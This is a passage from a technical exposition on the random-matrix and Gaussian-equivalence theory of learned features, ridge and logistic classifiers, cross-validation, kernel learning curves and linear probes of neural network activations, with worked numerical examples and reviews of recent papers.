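A large step changes F by an amount as large as F itself. Suppose all second-layer weights start equal, and let κ be the input's component along β̂. Every hidden unit then receives its old random input plus the same term rκ, where r is the strength of the new direction. Because all p units share this term, its effect does not average out.

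Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, describe the result as another conditional Gaussian equivalence. Up to a rescaling of F,

x ≈ c₀(κ)1 + c₁(κ)Fa + c₂(κ)z

This is the earlier formula for random features, except that the three constants are now functions of κ, for example c₀(κ) = E σ(ε + rκ). The features are Gaussian conditional on κ, but not unconditionally. The score can therefore be nonlinear along β̂, but remains linear in every direction orthogonal to β̂.

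### What one step can learn

With equal initial second-layer weights, the nonlinear part of the score must be a combination of two functions, c₀(κ) and κc₁(κ). Unless the target is also such a combination, some error remains however many examples the step uses. Starting the second layer with k different values raises the number of functions to 2k. The remaining error can also disappear if one of the functions happens to match the target. For example, when the activation and the target are both the error function erf, setting r = √3 makes c₀(κ) equal to erf(κ), and Ba and colleagues prove that the test error then shrinks in proportion to d/n. For large steps in general, they had only an upper bound, not an exact formula.

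Cui and colleagues supply one, using the replica method. They also replace the part of the updated F outside the new direction with a random matrix of matching size. Their predictions closely match real two-layer networks with d = 2,000. For the sine target, one step brings the error below 0.064, the limit for fixed features.

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) prove most of this in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*. They derive a deterministic equivalent for the updated features and use it to obtain the limiting error of ridge regression. The proof requires n₀ to grow slightly faster than d, at least like d^(1+c) for some c > 0, in which case β̂ points exactly along the teacher in the limit. If n₀ is only proportional to d, they show that the rest of F acquires correlations that Cui and colleagues ignore. The published learning curves are in this regime,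 so the formulas there are a good approximation rather than a proved limit. The proof also assumes that the target is a bounded function of t with a bounded slope, which excludes the sign function.

### A second step, and more layers

A single step finds one direction and needs a linear part in the target. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, work out what a second step adds when the step sizes grow like p^α₁ and p^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. The second update contains new directions of the form

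β̂ₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢŷᵢᵏaᵢ, k = 1, 2, …

where ŷᵢ = β̂′aᵢ is what the first step's direction predicts for example i. The k-th term has size of order p^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)), so it matters only for k up to α₂/(1/2 − α₁). If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, there are no new directions, and two steps on the same data amount to a single longer one.

Whether the new directions are useful depends on whether the data are reused. On fresh examples, ŷᵢ contains no information about yᵢ beyond the linear part of the target, so a direction without a linear part goes undetected. On reused examples, ŷᵢ includes the example's own contribution, yᵢ|aᵢ|²/n ≈ (d/n)yᵢ. This is the familiar gap between training and test scores, but it helps here because it puts higher powers of the label into the average, and these can correlate with t even when the label itself does not.

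Moniri and Hassani confirm this for the cubic target t³ − 3t, which has no linear part. With 40,000 examples, d = 14,000 and 20,000 hidden units, a direction aligned with the target appears after two steps on the same data but not on fresh data. Reusing the data would not help with the slab labels. Their formula gives zero alignment for any target that is symmetric in t, because every power of such a label is also symmetric. They cite an earlier result that finding a target's direction in one step takes on the order of dᵏ examples, where k is the degree of the target's lowest-degree part. For the slab, that is d² examples, the same growth rate at which fixed random features begin to learn quadratics.

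Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, extend the one-step analysis to many layers by dropping the nonlinearity. After one step, the matrix of inner products between examples gains a rank-one term in every layer. Its strength in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, so it is 14 times as strong in the third layer as in the first. Ridge regression on the new features gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, so at the same penalty a classifier's predicted labels would not change. The rescaling can lower the squared error by undoing some of the penalty's shrinkage, but only if the inputs vary strongly along a direction aligned with the target. For isotropic inputs, no choice of penalty and step size beats a well-tuned ridge regression on the original features.

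### Training for many steps

None of these results covers ordinary training, which takes thousands of steps, updates all layers together and uses the same examples throughout. Ba and colleagues' theorem for small steps requires the number of steps to stay fixed as n grows. In their simulations, the Gaussian predictions work well for 50 small steps but can fail if training continues longer. Moniri and Hassani analyze only two steps, describe the first-layer weights rather than the test error, and exclude the largest step size, which Cui and colleagues analyze for a single step.

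The most restrictive assumption may be the fresh data for the second layer. It makes F independent of the examples used to fit w, so training and test features have the same distribution given F. When one data set trains both layers, F depends on each training example, and the leave-one-out and swapping arguments would have to account for how removing an example changes the features as well as the weights. The assumption is more natural for a linear classifier fitted to a network that was already trained on other data. Even then, the conditional models here need a short list of directions to condition on. Theory provides this list after one training step, but after thousands of steps it would have to come from the trained network itself.

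## Tests on real data

The mixture formulas require the class means and covariances, and the teacher-student formulas require the feature covariance and the strength of the hidden signal. Earlier sections treated these quantities as known, but for a real data set they have to be estimated. When p is comparable to n, the obvious estimates can be badly wrong.

### Estimating the inputs

In the running example with n = 1,000 and p = 500, the squared length of the estimated mean μ̂ is about |μ|² + p/n = 2.75, while the true value |μ|² is 2.25. If we use 2.75 in the averaging classifier's formula, the predicted error is 6.4% instead of 8.7%.

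The discrepancy is larger for Fisher's discriminant. Its error formula depends on μ′Σ⁻¹μ, which is also 2.25 here, but the natural estimate μ̂′S⁻¹μ̂ tends to (2.25 + g)/(1 − g) = 5.5, where g = p/n. With this estimate, the formula predicts an error of 5.6%, while the actual error is 16.9%.

Random matrix theory also supplies corrections. Subtracting tr(S)/n from |μ̂|² removes its bias, and when p is below n, (1 − g)μ̂′S⁻¹μ̂ − g tends to μ′Σ⁻¹μ. Some scalars can be estimated directly from the training data, without estimating Σ. For ridge least squares, δ is one of these, because (1/n) tr(SQ) tends to δ/(1 + δ). This limit follows from the same leave-one-out step that gave the Marchenko–Pastur equation.

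The teacher-student model requires the variance of the teacher's score, which is unknown for real data. Sur and Candès's subsampling method can estimate it using the separability threshold. But the method assumes that the labels follow a logistic curve, so its estimate could be biased if they do not.

### Forecasts and cross-validation

Many experiments estimate the means and covariances from far more examples than the classifier trains on, often from the whole data set. Such an experiment tests whether the means and covariances determine the error once they are known. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the error in advance, because a forecast can use only the n training examples. Someone with more labelled examples could measure the error directly on those not used for training.

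The obvious competitor to a true forecast is cross-validation. Ten-fold cross-validation splits the training set into ten parts, trains on nine of them, counts the errors on the tenth, and repeats this for every part. It needs no model of the data. For averaging in the running example at n = 1,000 and p = 500, where the true error is 8.7%, the methods compare as follows, if the formula may assume identity covariance:

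| Method | Typical estimate | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with the raw \|μ̂\|² | 6.4% | 0.4 |
| Formula with the corrected \|μ̂\|² | 8.7% | 0.6 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 9.0% | 0.9 |

The corrected formula varies less than cross-validation because it assumes the shape of the score distribution, while cross-validation counts about 90 mistakes. This advantage disappears if the assumption is wrong. With the random-sign feature at p/n = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives an error of 8.4% when the true error is 1.6%, while cross-validation would come close to the true value.

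Cross-validation is biased because it trains on fewer examples than the full dataset contains. The bias is usually small, but it can be severe near p = n. With 1,000 examples and 900 features, Fisher's discriminant has an error of 34.4%. Ten-fold cross-validation would give an estimate close to 50%, because it trains on 900 examples at a time, and the error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of features.

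Leaving out one example at a time avoids this problem, and the theory makes this possible with a single fit. Inverting the proximal map, r = R + δℓ′(R), recovers each left-out score r from the training score R. This shortcut does not require normally distributed features.

A formula can also predict the effect of collecting more data, which cross-validation cannot measure. In the running example, increasing n from 1,000 to 2,000 would lower the error of averaging from 8.7% to 7.7%.

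### Images as Gaussian mixtures

Early comparisons with real data modeled the whole data set as a single Gaussian. This worked well for least-squares regression but left considerable discrepancies for classification. In 2021, Loureiro and colleagues gave each class its own Gaussian. On MNIST, which has 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the task was to separate even digits from odd ones. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same number of clothing images, it was to separate clothes from accessories.

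For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, the predicted training loss and test error agreed well with the measured values over a range of training set sizes. The agreement persisted when the pixels were passed through a layer of random features. The paper shows this in plots but does not quantify the remaining gap. It also leaves unclear whether the means and covariances came from the n training images alone, so it is safest to read the result as a test of whether the formulas have the right form.

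Each class in the digit task contains five different digits, so a single Gaussian is a crude description of each class. The result therefore shows that the formula can work on data that do not look Gaussian, but we cannot predict from it when the formula will work.

Mai and Liao looked for the conditions on Fashion-MNIST. They trained on 512 images, estimated the means and covariances from all available images in each class, and used principal component analysis to find the main factors in the data. They then compared accuracy on the images with accuracy on simulated data from the matching Gaussian mixture:

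- For classes 3 and 7 (dresses and sneakers), the leading factors look roughly normal, and the two accuracies are close for squared, logistic and squared hinge loss.
- For classes 4 and 5 (coats and sandals), the leading factors are strongly skewed, and the accuracies differ for all three losses.

The experiment also reproduced the special behaviour of squared loss. Tested on real images of coats and sandals, a squared-loss classifier trained on simulated Gaussian data did practically as well as one trained on real images. This was not true of the other two losses. Squared loss was less accurate than the others on this pair, but the three differed little in accuracy on dresses and sneakers.

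These results support the factor-model theory's explanation, but only qualitatively. The theorem requires factors with symmetric noise, so it does not cover the skewed factors of coats and sandals. It also requires independent factors, while principal components are only uncorrelated. The evidence again consists of plots.

Yaakoubi and colleagues classify MNIST digits, with 3 and 6 combined in one class and 4 and 7 in the other. The test scores are clearly not normal, and approximating them as normal or replacing the data with Gaussian data predicts the wrong test performance. Their corrected score distribution closely matches both the histogram of scores and the measured performance.

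This could be consistent with the 2021 result if the replacements differ. Yaakoubi and colleagues define performance universality by matching the mean and covariance of all the inputs together. If they did the same here, part of the mismatch comes from merging the two classes into one Gaussian, which gives the wrong error even in the running example. Their correction also uses more information, because its equations average over the actual distribution of the images.

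### Learning curves for kernel regression

The most complete prediction from raw data so far is for regression. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predict the squared test error of kernel ridge regression as a function of n, using the covariance of the inputs and a polynomial expansion of the target. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on a very large set of nonlinear features, which are defined implicitly by a similarity function called the kernel.

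Their method approximates the kernel's eigenfunctions, the patterns that the regression learns more or less independently, by products of Hermite polynomials in the principal components of the data. The eigenvalue of each product is

c_ℓ × the product of the variances of its components

where ℓ is the total degree, c_ℓ depends on the kernel, and a component that appears squared counts twice. The regression needs fewer examples to learn patterns with larger eigenvalues.

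Suppose c_ℓ falls by a factor of 10 with each degree. A quadratic function of a component with variance 1 then has a tenth of the eigenvalue of a linear function of the same component. A linear function of a component with variance 0.05 has a twentieth of that eigenvalue, so the regression learns the quadratic function first. With isotropic inputs, it would learn all linear functions before any quadratic one. Image data have very unequal variances, so a model can learn some nonlinear patterns long before n reaches the order of d².

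The target's coefficients are harder to estimate because Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated for Gaussian data, are slightly correlated on real data. Estimating each coefficient separately therefore counts some of the target's variance more than once. Karkada and colleagues avoid this by making the polynomials uncorrelated on the sample, one after another, before they estimate the coefficients. They then put the eigenvalues and coefficients into known formulas for the error of kernel ridge regression.

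The predicted curves closely match experiments on CIFAR-5m (synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The targets included artificial polynomials and two-valued versions of the real labels. Even with the two-valued labels, the predictions are for squared error, not the share of misclassified images. The whole learning curve is predicted using a single estimate of the target, so at small n that estimate presumably uses more data than the regression does.

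Karkada and colleagues also describe when the eigenfunction approximation fails. It requires a kernel that is wide compared with the data, and data that are close enough to Gaussian. Some kernels also need inputs of nearly equal length, which requires the variance to be spread over many directions. Agreement worsens from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, so the approximation works better on complex images than on simple tables. The clear failure that Cherkaoui and colleagues reported for ensembles was also on tabular data, with only 30 features.

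### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, with the network's weights held fixed. Researchers use probes to test whether the activations contain a concept such as sarcasm. A language model has thousands of activations per layer, and labelled examples are often scarce, so p/n is rarely small.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, train logistic probes with a ridge penalty on six language models and six labelled text datasets, and choose the penalty on a validation set. They also steer the model by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations. Steering requires a direction that changes little when the training data change.

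The comparison includes the averaging classifier, which uses the difference between the class means. At the best layer, the tuned probe was on average 4.0 percentage points more accurate than averaging and 3.1 points more accurate than a logistic probe with a fixed penalty. If the activations were a balanced isotropic Gaussian mixture, no method could have such an advantage over averaging. Part of the gain may come from the tuned probe first rescaling every activation to a variance of 1.

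Gao and colleagues base their theory on the teacher-student model with uncorrelated normal features and noisy logistic labels. A system of fixed-point equations gives the angle θ between the probe and the teacher for each combination of penalty, signal strength and n/p.

The model also predicts how stable a probe is across training samples. Two probes trained on independent samples share only the component along the teacher, so the cosine between them is about cos²θ. This is 0.69 for averaging in the running example at p/n = 1.

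The stability experiments are a more lenient test because each run drops a random fifth of the data, so any two runs share about 80% of their examples and much of their noise. In the running example, this overlap alone would raise the cosine from 0.69 to 0.94. The tuned probes had a median stability of 0.90, averaged over layers, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty. These figures are useful for comparing methods but overstate how stable a direction would be on new data.

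Gao and colleagues test the predicted effect of n/p on real activations in 12 combinations of model, data set and layer. In each, they train on six fractions of the data and correlate the measured accuracy with a predictor based on the theory. At the best penalty on their grid, the median correlation is 0.90 and the median rank correlation is 0.86.

This is a weak test. Accuracy almost always rises with n, so many increasing curves would correlate well with it, and a high correlation does not mean the predicted level is right. Choosing the best penalty also favours the theory. Because p is fixed within each combination, the experiment cannot show whether accuracy depends on n/p or on n alone.

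The experiments confirm that labelled activations are often nearly separable, which is the main reason a probe needs a penalty. Treating activations as normal and uncorrelated is a simplification. Gao and colleagues describe real activations as non-Gaussian and correlated, and rescaling each activation does not remove the correlations. There is also no direct test of the assumption of a logistic teacher. Lyu and colleagues provide some evidence for normal scores, since their cut-off normal curves fitted the training scores on ResNet-18 and BERT features.

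### The number of directions to keep

A probe can use only some of the directions in the activations. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) derives how many directions pretraining should keep for a later linear regression. In the paper's model, pretraining finds the top m principal components of unlabelled inputs. Least squares without a penalty then fits the labelled examples using only those components. The inputs are normally distributed, with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is larger.

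The noise in the fit peaks when m equals the number of labelled examples, for the same reason that unpenalised least squares fails at p = n. Choosing m well can therefore partly replace a ridge penalty.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 100 labelled examples, and the special direction has variance 10 and carries the entire signal. With unlimited unlabelled data, pretraining finds this direction exactly. Keeping only this direction adds about 1% of the label noise variance to the prediction error. Keeping all 1,000 directions adds 11% of the noise variance and also loses 25% of the signal variance.

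Strong compression is risky when unlabelled data are scarce, because the leading component may then be unrelated to the special direction. If that direction has variance 1.5, for example, principal component analysis cannot detect it until there are more than 4p unlabelled inputs. Njaradi and colleagues find that larger representations do better in such cases. Compression also fails if the signal lies in other directions. Their formulas also give the number of unlabelled inputs that would lower the error as much as one labelled example. In some regimes, adding one unlabelled input lowers the error more than adding one labelled example.

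They report that the predictions also hold for trained autoencoders when there are more samples than features, and that probes of pretrained transformers show similar patterns.

### What a successful probe shows

Even if we could predict a probe's accuracy perfectly, we would learn little from it about how the network organises its activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that probes can also be accurate on untrained networks. In their simulation, a fixed random map turns two hidden coordinates into 256 inputs for a small network. When the network has random weights and only about 100 output features, a linear readout recovers the coordinates almost perfectly.

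They propose three further checks:

- **Reverse predictivity:** the share of the variance of the activations that a linear function of the concept explains.
- **Spectral concentration:** whether the leading principal components are linear functions of the concept.
- **Transfer:** whether a probe trained under one condition, such as one drawing style, works under another.

At 1,024 features, reverse predictivity is about 0.2 for the random network. Training raises it to 0.78, and training with a penalty on large weights raises it to 0.99. A linear readout works almost perfectly in all three cases. Kutluozen and colleagues tested six pretrained vision transformers and found more structure than in a random network, but far less than there would be if the tested factors dominated the activations.

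Reverse predictivity needs careful interpretation in high dimensions. In the running example with p = 500, the label explains only 0.45% of the total variance, even though a linear classifier can be right 93.3% of the time. No single direction contains more than 0.65% of the variance, however, and the label explains 69% of the variance along the leading direction. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also divide reverse predictivity by its largest possible value. If the scores are low, the concept does not linearly dominate the representation, but high scores are not proof that it does.

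### How large n and p must be

Published curves match simulations at surprisingly small sizes:

| Experiment | n | p |
|---|---|---|
| Yaakoubi and colleagues, regression with a mixed loss | 50 | 30 |
| Deng and colleagues, double descent | 200 | up to 600 |
| Mai and Liao, factor mixture | 600 | 200 |
| Loureiro and colleagues, several classes | varies | 1,000 |
| Sur and Candès, logistic regression | 4,000 | 800 |

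Such plots usually show averages over many simulated data sets, which converge much faster than results on individual data sets. For the averaging classifier at p/n = 0.5, a second-order expansion gives an average test error within about 0.1 percentage points of its limit at n = 20 and p = 10, but the error still varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The standard deviation falls to 0.15 points at about 1,000 examples.

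Convergence is slower near a threshold. For Fisher's discriminant, estimating the covariance multiplies the squared margin by a random factor that tends to 1 − p/n. The relative fluctuation of this factor is about √(2p/(n(n − p))), so it is small only when n − p is large as well as n. With 1,000 examples and 900 features, the standard deviation of the discriminant's test error is about 1.4 percentage points, seven times as large as for averaging on the same data.
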